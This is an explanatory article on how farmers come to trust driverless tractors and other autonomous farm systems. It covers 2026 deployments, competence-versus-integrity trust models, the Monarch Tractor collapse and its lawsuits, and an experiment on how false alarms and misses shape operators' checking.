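# Trust in autonomous farm systems: competence, integrity and opaque behaviour

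## Autonomous farm machines and the people who supervise them

An autonomous farm system is a machine or control system that senses its surroundings, decides what to do and carries out a farm task, within goals and limits that a person sets. The driverless tractor is the most familiar kind. Others include carts that carry grain away from a combine harvester and small robots that treat grapevines at night. The operator is the farmer or worker who sets the machine up, is responsible for what it does, and supervises it from the cab, from the edge of the field or remotely on a phone.

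An operator outside the cab knows less about the work than a driver does. Devitt (2021), in *Cognitive factors that affect the adoption of autonomous agriculture*, observes that farmers who are physically present see, hear, smell and feel much more than the job requires. A farmer supervising from a tablet gets camera pictures, some readings and whatever alerts the system sends. Deciding from these whether to leave the machine alone is largely a matter of trust.

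### Driverless work in 2026

Most driverless tractors on commercial farms are ordinary tractors with an added kit. John Deere (2025) released its kit for tillage, the working of the soil between crops, in February 2025. It fits certain large tractors built since about 2020. Satellite guidance steers the tractor, and 16 cameras around the roof watch for obstacles. AGCO, a rival manufacturer, sells a kit called OutRun, made by its PTx brand. According to PTx's *Autonomous Retrofit Kit*, a farmer can move OutRun from one tractor to another and use it for tillage or for hauling grain at harvest. Power Progress' *Kubota unveils autonomous solution, concept robot* (2026) describes a narrow vineyard tractor, newly on the market in January, that mows and cultivates between the vines.

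The largest farms run several such tractors at once. U.S. Sugar, which grows cane in south Florida, uses five driverless John Deere tractors to prepare and cultivate land day and night, as Power Progress' *Sugar producer deploys autonomous tractor fleet* (2026) reported in May. One operator at a central command station oversees several of them. The company expects to extend the system across its 255,000 acres over the next decade. When it announced the fleet, it also expected better accuracy and higher production, but it published no measurements.

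Quint Pottinger, at the other end of the scale, farms about 2,000 acres of corn and soybeans around New Haven, Kentucky. In spring 2026 he planted with one modest tractor and a driverless kit from Sabanto, an Iowa company. *Meet the First U.S. Farmer to Plant His Entire Crop Autonomously* (Morgan, 2026) describes him as the first in the country. No-Till Farmer's *Autonomy Takes the Wheel*, citing the state's agriculture department, describes him as the first only in Kentucky, joining fewer than 50 farms nationwide. The narrower claim is safer because *Autonomy Comes to Kentucky Farm* (Miller, 2026) had already put the number of American farmers planting autonomously that spring at under 50. Pottinger assembled his system himself, connecting Sabanto's kit to a planter monitor from another company, Precision Planting. By November Sabanto was offering support for that line of monitors, according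 to High Plains Journal's *Sabanto Expands Autonomous Planting Capabilities* (2026).

People still do much of the work around these machines. On Pottinger's farm, someone has to refill the seed and fuel. Whoever comes in from the planter's direction checks the planter in the morning, Pottinger checks it at noon, the nearest person checks it in the evening, and Pottinger makes a last check from home at about 11 at night. The tractor may not travel on public roads without a driver, so he gave up some of his land and now needs the road only three or four times. A driver still sits in the combine at harvest.

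California demands more. Its workplace safety code, as The Mendocino Voice (2026) explains, requires an operator at the controls of any self-propelled machine, and it makes no exception for autonomous ones. Near Hopland, six robots carry ultraviolet lamps through 200 acres of organic vines after dark to suppress mildew. Nobody rides them, but a person in the field controls them. The European Union is writing the supervisor into law. Under the Machinery Regulation that applies from 20 January 2027, according to CEMA's *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, an autonomous mobile machine must send information and alerts to its supervisor, who can stop it, restart it or bring it to a safe position. (CEMA is the European association of farm machinery makers.)

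Manufacturers do not expect the driver to disappear soon. FarmingUK's *Driverless tractors promise farm savings but hurdles remain, report finds* summarises an industry study by the technology firm Hexagon, which expects hybrid machines to come first. The farmer would drive these to the field, then hand over to the tractor for cultivation or drilling.

### One job from start to finish

*What We've Learned After Two Years of John Deere Autonomous Tillage* (Kramer, 2026) gives the fullest account of a driverless job. It is an interview with Tyler Zima, who manages tillage and autonomy products at the dealer RDO Equipment. RDO sells the system, so the successes he reports may be somewhat overstated, but he is frank about the failures.

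The job begins with somebody mapping the field by driving along its edge, in the tractor or in a utility vehicle with a satellite receiver, because the tool might hit a fence post if the boundary were drawn from satellite images. In the first year Zima's team made these boundaries as exact as they could, but the tractors handled irregular corners badly. Now the rule of thumb is to exclude any part less than about four passes wide and leave it for a person to finish.

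The operator loads the work plan in the cab, sets how the tractor will turn at the end of each pass, picks a starting point and climbs out. About 150 feet from the machine, the operator gets a prompt in the phone app and swipes to start the work. The tractor honks, beeps and flashes its lights, then sets off along a path the software has planned. The operator can then watch the cameras, pause the work or send the tractor to a chosen spot for fuel. Iowa Agribusiness Radio Network's *Farmers see stronger results from Deere autonomous tillage* (2025) adds that the operator can also change the tractor's speed or the depth of the tool by phone.

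If dust covers about 70% of the cameras' view, the tractor stops and restarts by itself once the air clears. When the wind is behind it, the tractor may do this repeatedly, and Zima concedes that on such a day a farmer might as well drive. If the cameras detect an object the tractor cannot pass, the system sends five pictures to Blue River, a company that monitors the machines remotely. The tractor then often goes round the object and rejoins its line on the far side. If the cameras detect a person or a vehicle, the tractor stops and will not resume until an operator returns to the field. The operator receives a phone alert with an image.

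Accounts differ on who decides in the middle case. Zima says Blue River's staff give the go-ahead. His interviewer, in the same conversation, says the farmer decides by phone, and a Deere manager says the same in AgriNews' *John Deere brings autonomous tillage operation to farmers* (2025). The difference matters because a supervising operator who sees the tractor set off again may be depending on a stranger's judgement as well as on the machine.

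A John Deere technology lead writes in TechRadar's *The rise of the autonomous farm* that alerts can also concern the quality of the work or the condition of the machine. Pottinger told Miller that when he gets a message, he can fix the fault remotely, let planting continue if the problem is small, or send the tractor to a set place where someone can inspect it. In one case that spring, the planter was not placing seed deep enough at 3.5 miles an hour, so he slowed it to 2.8. The field took an hour and a half longer to plant, and the corn came up well.

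Zima thinks the system hardly pays unless it frees the operator for at least two hours at a stretch. In 2024 his customers' tractors often stopped for things that did not seem to warrant it. In autumn 2025 RDO had seven tractors running, and on almost half of about 70 working days they logged five hours or more of driverless time, though not always without a break. Over the year they covered 13,000 acres. On this one dealer's own figures, that is real progress, but the tractors are still far from working without anyone's attention.

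### What the operator stands to lose

A planting mistake lasts all season. Seed planted too shallow at two in the morning may show up as a thin stand weeks later, when the good planting days are over. PTx Trimble's *What Autonomy Could Mean to Your Farm*, a sponsored article, gives the short tillage and planting windows as its main reason for buying an autonomy kit. Those short windows also make a breakdown expensive.

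The machines are also expensive. Sabanto's kit sells for $70,000. Pottinger told Miller that the tractor with its automation cost $190,000 and the planter another $90,000, while No-Till Farmer reports about $200,000 for everything. Pottinger raised money by selling both of his large planters and two big tractors, so he had no obvious substitute if the new system failed in April. He also risked losing the farm. According to Morgan, he was coming off three years of drought and had talked with his lender about cutting costs or getting out.

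The most serious risk is to other people. A tillage tractor weighs many tons and pulls steel through the ground, and its operator may be 400 miles away, in Zima's example. If the cameras miss a worker crossing the field, there is no one in the cab to brake. California's regulators have twice refused to relax their rule, the first time after the state's safety agency found too few empirical studies of autonomous equipment. Michael Miiller, who represented winegrape growers on the state's advisory committee, told The Mendocino Voice that the process was stuck because the labour unions wanted data from Californian farms, but the existing rule forbids the work that would produce it.

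### Automatic, partially autonomous and autonomous

Sellers apply the word "autonomous" to very different machines. Devitt, adapting earlier work on unmanned aircraft, separates three levels.

An *automatic* system carries out a predefined process. It takes readings from sensors and follows rules to a programmed result, which makes it predictable. Auto-steer on a tractor and timed irrigation programmes are examples. A person starts the system, watches it and steps in when needed.

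A system with *partial autonomy* perceives its environment, handles uncertainty, compares possible actions and makes decisions that lead to unscripted actions. People still set its goals and limits. Devitt's examples include tractors that choose their own path across a field, avoid obstacles and return to a charging station when the battery runs low.

In the strict sense, an *autonomous* system forms its own higher-level intentions and needs no human oversight. A farm that ran with no farmer on site or directing it remotely would qualify.

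Devitt wrote in 2021 that no agricultural technology was yet autonomous in the strict sense and that almost all robots labelled "autonomous" belonged to the middle level, partial autonomy. The 2026 machines described here also belong to that level. In Deere's tillage system, steering along a stored line is automatic, while detecting an obstacle and finding a way round it is partial autonomy. The farmer still decides whether to till that field today, and how deep. In June, Sabanto (2026) announced that it had combined its tractor kit with a sprayer that identifies individual weeds and crop plants and makes the tractor change speed as conditions change. The company calls this fully autonomous, meaning that the cab is empty, but it is partially autonomous by Devitt's definitions because the grower chooses the job.

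An empty cab is a poor guide to a machine's level of autonomy. Deere's See & Spray system decides where to apply herbicide while a driver sits at the wheel, and customers used it on more than 5 million acres in 2025, by the company's count in Robotics & Automation News' *John Deere customers use autonomous ‘See & Spray’ technology*. The Society of Automotive Engineers' six-stage scale, which farm companies often borrow, measures how much of the driving a vehicle does, from no automation to full automation. PTx Trimble places agriculture as a whole between the stages it calls partial and conditional automation, and its own OutRun kit higher, at "high automation". A tractor could reach the top of that scale and still have only partial autonomy in Devitt's sense, as long as a person told it what to do and why.

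The middle level, partial autonomy, is also the awkward one to supervise. An operator can learn an automatic machine's rules and use them to predict what it will do. A partially autonomous machine may do something its operator has never seen before, and the operator is still responsible for it.

### Trust, trustworthiness, reliance and calibration

Trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to what a machine or its maker does, based on an expectation of how they will act. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) take the element of vulnerability from the management scholar Roger Mayer. They also use an account by the engineers John Lee and Katrina See, who treat trust as an attitude that shapes reliance, namely the belief that an agent will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain. On both accounts, trust is a state of mind that requires something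 to be at stake, so a farmer can admire a demonstration tractor on a dealer's land without trusting it with anything.

Trustworthiness consists of the qualities in a machine and its maker that would justify trust, whether or not the operator perceives them. Devitt sorts these qualities into competence, which is ability at the task, and integrity, which covers motives and honesty. A planter that keeps to its set depth all night is trustworthy in that respect, even if its owner worries that it won't.

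Reliance is whether the operator leaves the machine to work or checks and overrides it. Trust encourages reliance, but either can occur without the other. Suppose a grower's only tractor driver falls ill with two dry days left before a week of rain. The grower relies on the driverless tractor because no other machine is available, but doesn't trust it and fully expects it to make a mess of the corners. A neighbour who has watched the same tractor for two seasons trusts it enough to hand over a field tomorrow, but can't rely on it because they cannot find $70,000 for the kit. Beltrão and colleagues caution that it remains uncertain how far a disposition to trust turns into behaviour.

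Pottinger's season involved both reliance and trust. Before planting, he hoped to check the machine only every six hours, though Sabanto recommends every four. Once the planter was in the field, he was checking every five minutes. He had sold his other planters, so he had to rely on this one whether or not he trusted it. Trust came later, as the text alerts proved dependable. The more he trusted them, he told No-Till Farmer, "the more you're able to just let it do its thing." This is one enthusiastic farmer's recollection of a season that went well, so it illustrates the difference between reliance and trust but isn't evidence about farmers in general.

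Calibration is the match between how much an operator trusts a system and how trustworthy it is. An operator who trusts too little watches the machine so closely that they might as well drive it, while one who trusts too much misses faults. Checking less often is sensible only if the machine is trustworthy enough, which depends partly on how often its alerts miss a fault or report one that is not there. Beltrão and colleagues treat the answer "I trust it completely" as a possible warning sign, though this is a premise of their work rather than a result. Their reasoning applies to farms, but their numbers do not, because the 938 people they surveyed were judging facial recognition and biometric payment from short videos.

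### Trust and adoption

Trust is only one of the things that determine whether a farmer buys a driverless machine, though makers tend to speak as if it were the last obstacle to a sale. Precision Farming Dealer's *Farmers Gain Trust in Autonomy with PTx OutRun Retrofit Kit* quotes a PTx marketing manager as saying that driverless equipment "just has to gain trust". But a farmer may trust the tractor and still lack the phone signal it needs, or farm in California, where state rules have restricted driverless tractors. Another may buy before trusting the machine. Zima says some of RDO's early customers took on driverless tillage because they expected the technology to spread to other jobs and wanted to understand it by then. Pottinger bought because his equipment costs were ruining him.

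Devitt divides adoption into three phases with different obstacles. In the purchase phase, a person decides to use a technology, pays for it and has it installed. The main barriers are cost and doubt that the technology will bring an overall advantage. In first use, the owner fits the system to the farm's coordinates, soil and crops, learns to run it and discovers its limits. People put a lot of effort into this phase, and the obstacles are mainly confusing interfaces, obscure instructions and machines they cannot get to work. Long-term use begins when this initial burst of activity ends and the machine becomes part of the routine. The obstacles are then poor servicing, a product that does not adapt to changing needs, and more information than anyone has time to read.

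Trust can rise or fall in any of these phases, and Devitt notes that some of the mental factors behind it show only after prolonged or intense use. Farms can offer only limited evidence of these factors so far, because nearly all the testimony comes from people in their first use of the machine or not long past it. Pottinger has planted two crops without a driver, and RDO's most experienced customers had completed four tillage seasons by the start of 2026. Farmers can also give up a machine without losing trust in it. Devitt gives the example of a farmer who stops flying a drone because there is never time to study its pictures. That farmer may still consider the pictures accurate.

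## Competence and integrity as two parts of trust

Devitt models trust as a function of competence and integrity, T = f(C, I). She divides competence into skills, reliability and experience, and integrity into motives, honesty and character. She takes a machine's motives, honesty and character to be those of the people who made it. She introduced the model in a 2018 book chapter and applied it to farms in a 2021 paper.

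Devitt gives the example of a fruit-picking robot that gets stuck behind a fallen branch or in mud on the way to the orchard, which is a failure of competence. The operator may be annoyed but adapts by walking the route beforehand, clearing debris and laying temporary bridges over the bad patches. If the company behind the robot keeps the data the robot collects and charges the farmer to see it, that is a failure of integrity, which she expects to do more damage.

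Devitt's proposal is conceptual, with no experiment and a hypothetical fruit picker. She also does not define the six ingredients. Most are fairly easy to apply, but experience is harder because a new tractor has never worked a field. Devitt presumably means the hours of fieldwork on which engineers trained or tested the software.

### Three-part models from management and engineering

Researchers had divided trust into similar parts long before anyone applied the idea to farm robots. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, tabulates fourteen earlier accounts of what trust rests on. Five of these have two parts, roughly ability and intention. The oldest, from 1953, pairs a person's expertise with their motivation to lie.

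Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, divide trust into ability, integrity and benevolence. Ability is the set of skills that lets someone get results in a particular field. Integrity is how closely they keep to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. Benevolence is how closely their motives match the trusting person's.

Some evidence supports this model for people's trust in managers. Mayer and Davis (1999), in *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management*, followed employees of an organisation for 14 months. When it introduced an appraisal system that staff found more acceptable, their trust in top management rose, and the three factors accounted for the link between the appraisals and the trust. The study doesn't show whether farmers judge a sprayer in the same way.

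Lee and See adapt the three parts of trust to machines. *Performance* is what the automation does, including how reliably and predictably it does it. *Process* is how it works, particularly whether its algorithms suit the situation. *Purpose* is why its designers built it, and whether the operator is using it for that.

| Devitt | Mayer and colleagues | Lee and See | What a farmer might ask about a driverless planter |
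|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Ability | Performance | Does it hold its depth all night? |
| Integrity | Integrity | Process | Does the company keep its word? Does the software work in a sensible way? |
| Integrity | Benevolence | Purpose | Did the company build it for farms like mine, and does it want me to do well? |

The middle row needs two questions because integrity and process match only loosely. Lee and See pair them because a principled person, like a well-understood machine, behaves consistently. But an honest company can write a bad steering algorithm, which would give the planter a poor process even though nobody lacked integrity. A farmer who knew the reason would see the problem as one of competence.

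Devitt imagines a robot that picks different fruit from what good practice would suggest, for reasons its operator cannot work out, and she treats this as a loss of integrity. In Lee and See's scheme, it is a problem of process and implies nothing about anyone's motives. The distinction matters because a better explanation or algorithm would fix a faulty process, but a farmer who suspects the company's motives may want a different company.

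### Honest makers that do not care

Devitt includes motives in integrity, so her model has no separate category for benevolence. This makes it harder to distinguish a company that lies from one that keeps its word but is indifferent to its customers.

Monarch Tractor, a Californian start-up founded in 2018, sold battery-electric tractors with a driverless mode to vineyards and other farms. It had closed by April 2026. According to *Monarch Tractors Promised to Save American Wine With AI*, in the drinks magazine VinePair, the tractors depended on Monarch's online services and stopped working when the company closed. Tom Gamble, a wine grower who bought several in 2023, told the magazine that he and his team had to crawl underneath one to unlock its wheels and get it back to the shed. He heard nothing from the company, and he and his neighbours have been trying to hack the software.

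Even if Monarch had honestly told every buyer that the tractor needed the company's servers, the owners would have ended up in the same position. Monarch had made no provision for their interests once it had no further use for them, such as a mode that worked offline. In Mayer's terms, the company showed too little benevolence, possibly with its integrity intact. A bankrupt company can do little for its customers, but Monarch's engineers chose to make the tractors depend on its servers while it still had money.

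The distinction affects what a buyer should do. A farmer who thinks a company lies should check everything it says, while one who thinks it is honest but indifferent can believe the brochure and bargain for spare parts and an offline mode before signing. A farmer who saw only a single low score for integrity would not know which to do.

A person can also be kind without being principled. Suppose a dealer's technician switches off an oversensitive safety stop so that a customer can finish planting before the rain. The technician wants to help the customer but has put everyone else in the field at risk.

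Devitt's simpler version can still be defended. Few farmers expect a tractor company to care about them, and a contract can partly substitute for benevolence. A company paid only for acres planted to the right depth has a reason to want them planted properly, whether or not its staff care about the farm. Devitt also lists motives as an ingredient, so anyone using her model could still score them separately from honesty, and would lose that detail only by reducing the list to one number.

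### Three ways to combine the two parts

Devitt leaves the function f unspecified, but the choice of function can determine which of two machines a farmer trusts more.

Suppose two planters are each scored out of 10 for competence (C) and integrity (I). A skilled planter with a dishonest maker scores C = 9 and I = 2, and a clumsy planter with an honest maker scores C = 3 and I = 7. Trust (T) can be calculated from these scores in three ways. A weighted sum gives T = wC + (1 − w)I, where w is the weight given to competence. A product gives T = C × I. With a minimum threshold on integrity, here 5, trust equals competence if integrity reaches the threshold and is otherwise zero.

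| Form of f | Skilled planter, dishonest maker | Clumsy planter, honest maker | More trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, w = 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.0 | Skilled |
| Product | 18 | 21 | Clumsy |
| Threshold, minimum I = 5 | 0 | 3 | Clumsy |

The scales differ, so only the order within each row means anything.

With a weighted sum, enough skill can make up for any amount of dishonesty. At equal weights, a flawless machine from a maker with no integrity would still score 5. The skilled planter scores higher than the clumsy one as long as competence carries more than 5/11 (about 45%) of the weight. If competence carries only 30%, the clumsy planter scores 5.8 and the skilled one 4.1.

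If trust is competence multiplied by integrity, a zero on either means no trust, and raising one adds more trust when the other is high. One extra point of competence adds 7 to the clumsy planter's trust score, because its integrity score is 7, but only 2 to the skilled planter's, because its integrity score is 2. The honest maker therefore gains more trust by improving its machine.

With a threshold, the result depends on where the farmer sets the minimum for honesty. If it is 2 or lower, the farmer trusts the skilled planter more, by 9 to 3. If it is above 7, the farmer trusts neither. Honesty beyond the minimum adds no trust, which is hard to believe of real people.

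The threshold fits Devitt's description best. She expects operators to tolerate a clumsy robot, and even to buy the next model, so long as its integrity holds. A product alone cannot give that result, because swapping a machine's competence and integrity scores leaves trust in it unchanged. A weighted sum gives it only if integrity has the larger weight. The choice of f therefore largely determines in advance whether breaches of integrity reduce trust more than failures of competence do. Making that choice would first require measurements of how operators react to both, which Devitt's paper does not contain.

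Multiplying the scores also requires a true zero, a point at which a maker has no integrity at all, and questionnaires do not have one. If a survey ran from 5 to 15 instead of 0 to 10, every score would go up by 5. The skilled planter would then get 14 × 7 = 98 and the clumsy one 8 × 12 = 96, reversing their order although nobody's opinion had changed. The order under a weighted sum would stay the same.

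These scores also assume that the farmer knows the truth about each machine and its maker. But trust depends on what the farmer believes, and a dishonest maker has good reason to hide its dishonesty. If the farmer believes the skilled planter's maker is honest and gives it 8 for integrity, that planter wins under all three forms.

### Whether a machine can have integrity

A tractor has no desires and cannot lie, so calling it honest or dishonest seems to be a category mistake, which means describing a thing in terms that cannot apply to anything of its kind. If this objection holds, the integrity half of Devitt's formula for trust is meaningless for machines.

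Lee and See accept that automation lacks intentionality, meaning that it has no aims or attitudes of its own. They see this as most troublesome for purpose, because loyalty, benevolence and shared values are central to trust between people.

They also describe an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, which suggests that people weigh different things when handing work to machines and to other people. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could pass control of a pump to a partner. Some were told the partner was an automatic controller and others that it was a human operator, but the same automatic controller ran the pump for everyone. Participants' trust in the partner was more closely tied to their decision to delegate when they thought it was a machine. When they thought it was a person, the decision also depended on how trustworthy they believed they themselves appeared.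 One explanation is that people feel they share responsibility with a human partner but keep all of it when the partner is a machine. A simulated pasteurisation plant is very different from a farm, but the result is evidence against assuming that trust in a tractor works just like trust in a hired driver.

Devitt replies that a machine's integrity comes from the intentions and behaviour of the design team responsible for producing and deploying it. Lee and See similarly say that automation embodies its designers' intentions. On this view, calling a tractor honest means that its makers are honest about it.

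The reply removes the category mistake, but competence now describes a machine and integrity describes people. A critic could say that the farmer has two separate attitudes, confidence in a tool and trust in a company, and that combining them adds nothing.

The critic would be right about a plough, because the maker's motives make little difference to how it cuts once the farmer has paid. But the maker of a connected tractor keeps acting through the machine after the sale, by changing its software, storing its records and running its servers. Gamble's tractors became useless because of what happened to a company, regardless of the condition of their motors. To predict what such a machine will do next season, a farmer has to predict what its maker will do, which is a good reason to judge the machine and its maker together.

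The objection does hold against inferring motives from the machine's manner. Lee and See warn that people may attribute intentions to automation as it takes on human characteristics such as speech. If a tractor plays a polite apology when it stops, the operator learns nothing about whether the company is honest.

### When several companies stand behind one machine

The members of a design team may not share one set of intentions. Monarch's founders, for example, disagreed. Carlo Mondavi, a co-founder and winemaker, wrote on Instagram that he had seen reliability problems on his own farm and wanted to change the hardware, while the chief executive, Praveen Penmetsa, believed software could solve most of them. Mondavi says he was pushed out, VinePair reports. This is only Mondavi's side of the dispute, but it shows that a customer who asked what "Monarch" intended might have got two different,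 sincere answers.

Many more people were involved between the tractors' design and their use in the field. The Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn assembled the tractors in Ohio until it sold the plant in August 2025. Independent dealers sold them. New Holland used Monarch's technology in its electric T4 tractor, according to World Agritech's *Caterpillar acquires Monarch assets* (2026), so a farmer who went by the badge would have been judging New Holland rather than Monarch. In April 2026, Transport Topics' *Caterpillar Buys Autonomous Electric Tractor Firm Monarch* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the construction-equipment maker Caterpillar had bought Monarch. Neither company had confirmed the sale when World Agritech covered it.

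A change of owner complicates Devitt's reply. If integrity lies in the design team's intentions, it stays with people who may have left. It could instead lie with whoever is now responsible for the machine, but then it can change suddenly without any change to the tractor itself. The second reading is more useful to an operator, because only the technology's current owner can decide whether the old tractors get another software update. But a company that buys a technology may have no duty to the people who bought the earlier machines.

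A dealer who repeats a maker's false claim in good faith is honest, but the customer is just as misled. In an article on the Monarch collapse that quotes Brett Davis, head of the dealers' association NAEDA, the trade magazine Farm Equipment reports that dealers cannot walk away when a product fails because they still have customers to face and loans to repay. Davis speaks for the dealers, but his complaint makes sense because the farmer's trust often rests on the dealer, the only party who knows the farmer personally, and the dealer may have no control over the software. Lee and See cite research on employees in which trust in a supervisor and trust in the organisation depended on different things. Likewise, a farmer's good opinion of the local dealer is weak evidence that the software company deserves trust.

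A machine's operator and owner may also be different people. On a large farm, the person supervising the tractors is an employee. If the owner used the tractors' cameras and logs to time workers' breaks, the operator would have grounds for suspicion even if the maker had been honest with the owner.

Devitt ties integrity to the people *liable* for the system where it works, so an operator can ask who is responsible for each thing that might go wrong. Whoever made a promise about driverless work is responsible for that promise, and whoever now controls the software is responsible for its updates. On a mixed planting rig like Quint Pottinger's, the answers would point to several companies, and a single value of I cannot represent them all. Averaging their values would also be misleading, because a dealer's honesty cannot make up for a failed server that the dealer has no power to restart.

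### When a maker overstates what its machine can do

A machine that cannot do its job lacks competence, and a maker that lies about it lacks integrity. A maker that overstates its machine's abilities seems to fall short on both counts, but how far depends on what it knew. It lied if it knew the claim was false, but if it believed the claim, it misjudged its own product, which is a failure of competence in the company as well as in the machine. Start-ups often fall in between, selling today what they sincerely expect a software update to deliver next year. A company that says plainly that the feature is still to come has been honest, even if the update never arrives.

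The dispute over Monarch's tractors is a documented example of this type. Adlin (2025) notes in *Monarch Overhyped 'Driver-Optional' Tractors, Ex-Dealer Says* that Monarch billed itself as the maker of "the world's first autonomous tractor". *Autonomous Electric Tractor Brings Artificial Intelligence to the Field*, a promotional article by the software company MathWorks, went further and credited the Monarch at Wente Vineyards, an early customer, with "complete autonomy". That wording is MathWorks' own, so it shows how people were describing the tractor, but not necessarily what Monarch told its buyers.

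Three dealers have sued Monarch. Burks Tractor of Idaho, which bought ten tractors for more than $750,000, filed first, in October 2025 (Pleasanton Weekly, 2026). Burks alleges that Monarch misrepresented the tractors as "fully autonomous and not limited by location or time", as quoted in Farm Equipment. It also alleges that after several attempts to make the tractors work, Monarch's sales team admitted, partly in writing, that the tractors had limited autonomy and could not run autonomously indoors. Two Washington dealers, Farmers Equipment Company and Burrows Tractor, filed similar complaints that December. Burrows says the tractors still could not work as promised more than two years after it signed up to sell them.

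These are all allegations, and Monarch's lawyers denied them in all three cases. The lawyers then withdrew early in 2026 because the company had stopped directing or paying them. As of March, no court had ruled on the claims, and the timetable set deadlines of 10 July for mediation and 25 September for motions.

The dealers could win their cases without showing that Monarch lied. Burks is suing for breach of contract and warranty, and a seller can break a warranty that it sincerely believed. The dealers could also win by default if nobody defends the cases, without a trial of the evidence on what Monarch knew. The most useful evidence would be the written admission that Burks describes, especially its date. Selling the tractors as unlimited would be dishonest if sales staff already knew of the limits, but it would look more like a mistake if they learned of them together with Burks while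 trying to get the machines working.

The evidence that the tractors disappointed many growers is stronger, because it comes from people outside the lawsuits. Ryan Carr, a winemaker, told VinePair that his tractor never became autonomous and was only really good for hauling a trailer at harvest. Patrick O'Connor, who makes wine in the Sierra Foothills, said his veered off and ran into vines. A grower quoted in Farm Equipment called the self-driving mode dangerous and said the tractor never worked without a driver. Dissatisfied customers are more likely than satisfied ones to talk to reporters, so these accounts do not show how common the failures were.

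Penmetsa maintains that the technology worked. In an interview for AgFunderNews' *Monarch Tractor CEO—‘We should have pivoted harder and faster’*, he cites more than 500 machines, over 130,000 hours of customer use and driverless tractors that pushed feed on dairy farms. The hours are weaker evidence than they seem, because they average about 260 per machine and he doesn't say how many of those hours were driverless. He declined to discuss the lawsuits.

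He also concedes that each type of farm took a huge effort to automate, which the company "learned the hard way". This is consistent with an honest mistake, since engineers who had a tractor working well on one dairy might easily have expected the same in vineyards. But it also makes the alleged sales claim look worse, because that claim promised autonomy in any location, which the company found it could not deliver. He does not say when the company found this out.

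The dealers' complaint that Monarch would not take the tractors back is weaker evidence about the company's character. Farm Equipment explains that manufacturers must by law repurchase qualifying new stock when a dealership ends, so a refusal looks bad. But by January 2026 Monarch was not paying its own lawyers, and it may not have had the money to buy tractors back. An earlier refusal, while it still had money, would be more damning. Penmetsa told AgFunderNews that customers became hard to support once Monarch had switched from selling tractors to licensing technology. That suggests Monarch put its own survival ahead of its existing customers, which is a matter of benevolence more than of honesty.

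When the tractor fails in the vines, the farmer who believed the claim loses trust in both parts of Devitt's formula. The farmer lowers the estimate of the tractor's competence and also starts to question everything else the company has said. A written description can create trust before anyone has used the machine. Lee and See describe work by Muir and Moray in which operators who had read about an automated system's purpose started out with a high level of trust in that purpose. They add that trust suffers when what people observe conflicts with what they had inferred, and they cite a study of managers in which a mismatch between stated intentions and actions was particularly harmful.

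A maker or dealer can avoid most of this by stating the limits beforehand. If a customer already knows Tyler Zima's rule about leaving irregular corners to a person, seeing the tractor leave one untilled gives them no reason to doubt anyone's honesty.

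## How operators judge a machine's competence

Operators learn how competent a machine is mainly by watching it work, although a dealer can explain its limits beforehand. An operator supervising from a distance has little to watch. Most of the time the phone is silent, which the operator takes to mean that nothing is wrong. Occasionally it sounds an alert, and the operator has to decide whether to go and look. The alert may be a false alarm, sent when nothing is wrong, and silence may mean a miss, a problem that triggered no alert.

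A manufacturer could combine both kinds of error in one figure, such as "95% reliable". An operator needs to know more than that, and a 20-year-old experiment with a simulated combine harvester shows why.

### A combine, some deer and an imperfect alarm

In *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance on an Automated Aid*, Sanchez (2006) had people drive a simulated farm vehicle on a computer for an hour. Sanchez, Rogers and colleagues (2014) later published a journal version, *Understanding reliance on automation*, which calls the vehicle a virtual harvesting combine.

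Each person had to avoid deer while using the arrow keys to keep a drifting square inside a box, a rough equivalent of steering. The view ahead stayed hidden unless the person held down the space bar, which also disabled the steering keys. When an automatic detector registered a deer, a panel turned red, and the person could then press Enter to swerve round the deer. They lost one acre of harvest each time they hit a deer or swerved for a false alarm.

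The hour consisted of 240 events of 15 seconds each. The detector was wrong in 11 of them, so it was 95.4% reliable. For half the participants, the first ten errors were false alarms and the last was a miss. For the other half, the first ten were misses and the last was a false alarm. Sanchez told everyone only that the system was "very reliable, but not perfect".

Sanchez ran two separate experiments. One, in Iowa and Illinois, tested 20 men aged 19 to 29 who had driven tractors and combines. Sanchez calls them farmers. The other, in Atlanta, tested 60 students and 60 adults aged 65 to 75, all without that experience. In Atlanta he also varied whether the errors came throughout the hour, only in the first half or only in the second.

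### Why equal reliability calls for different checking

The detector made 11 errors for everyone, but what an alarm or a silence was worth depended on the kind of error.

| | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms that were true | 50 of 60 (83%) | 50 of 51 (98%) |
| Silences that were safe | 179 of 180 (99%) | 179 of 189 (95%) |
| Looks needed to catch the ten common errors | 60 | 189 |

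When most of the system's errors are false alarms, it makes sense for the operator to look outside at every alarm and otherwise keep steering. That takes 60 looks and catches ten errors, or one for every six looks. When most errors are misses, the alarms hardly need checking, but the system could miss a deer in any silent event. Catching the ten misses takes 189 looks, one for each silent event, or about 19 looks per error. The average look lasted 0.87 seconds, so the first policy takes about 52 seconds out of the hour's steering and the second nearly three minutes. If the operator checked the silent events when most errors were false alarms, it would take 180 looks to find a single missed deer.

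An engineer's error rates can also mislead an operator. When the detector's errors were mostly false alarms, it went off in 10 of the 189 events without deer, a false-alarm rate of 5.3%. But an operator doesn't count the events with no deer and no alarm. Of the 60 alarms the operator saw, 10 were false, or one in six.

The gap widens when real obstacles are rare. Sanchez's drivers met a deer nearly every minute. If a deer appeared only once an hour, a detector with the same error rates would give about 13 false alarms for every true one. This may partly explain the needless stops that Tyler Zima's customers had in 2024.

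Sanchez also made the two errors equally serious, which they rarely are on a farm, where a needless stop wastes a few minutes but failing to detect a person may kill them. A maker therefore has good reason to accept many false alarms, and a contact told Sanchez that most automated systems on farm vehicles did tend towards false alarms rather than misses.

### How people adjusted

People in the Atlanta study mostly adjusted their checking in the mathematically sensible direction. Those who experienced false alarms checked alarms more often, and those who experienced misses checked more often when no alarm sounded. The type of error accounted for about a third of the variation in how often people checked alarms and about a sixth in how often they checked when no alarm sounded.

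Students who had seen only misses needed about half an hour to stop checking alarms and start relying on them, although the alarms had been right every time. Students adjusted within about 12 minutes of the first errors when the detector had worked perfectly for the first 30 minutes. Sanchez suggests that these students already knew the system well enough to notice what kind of mistake it made.

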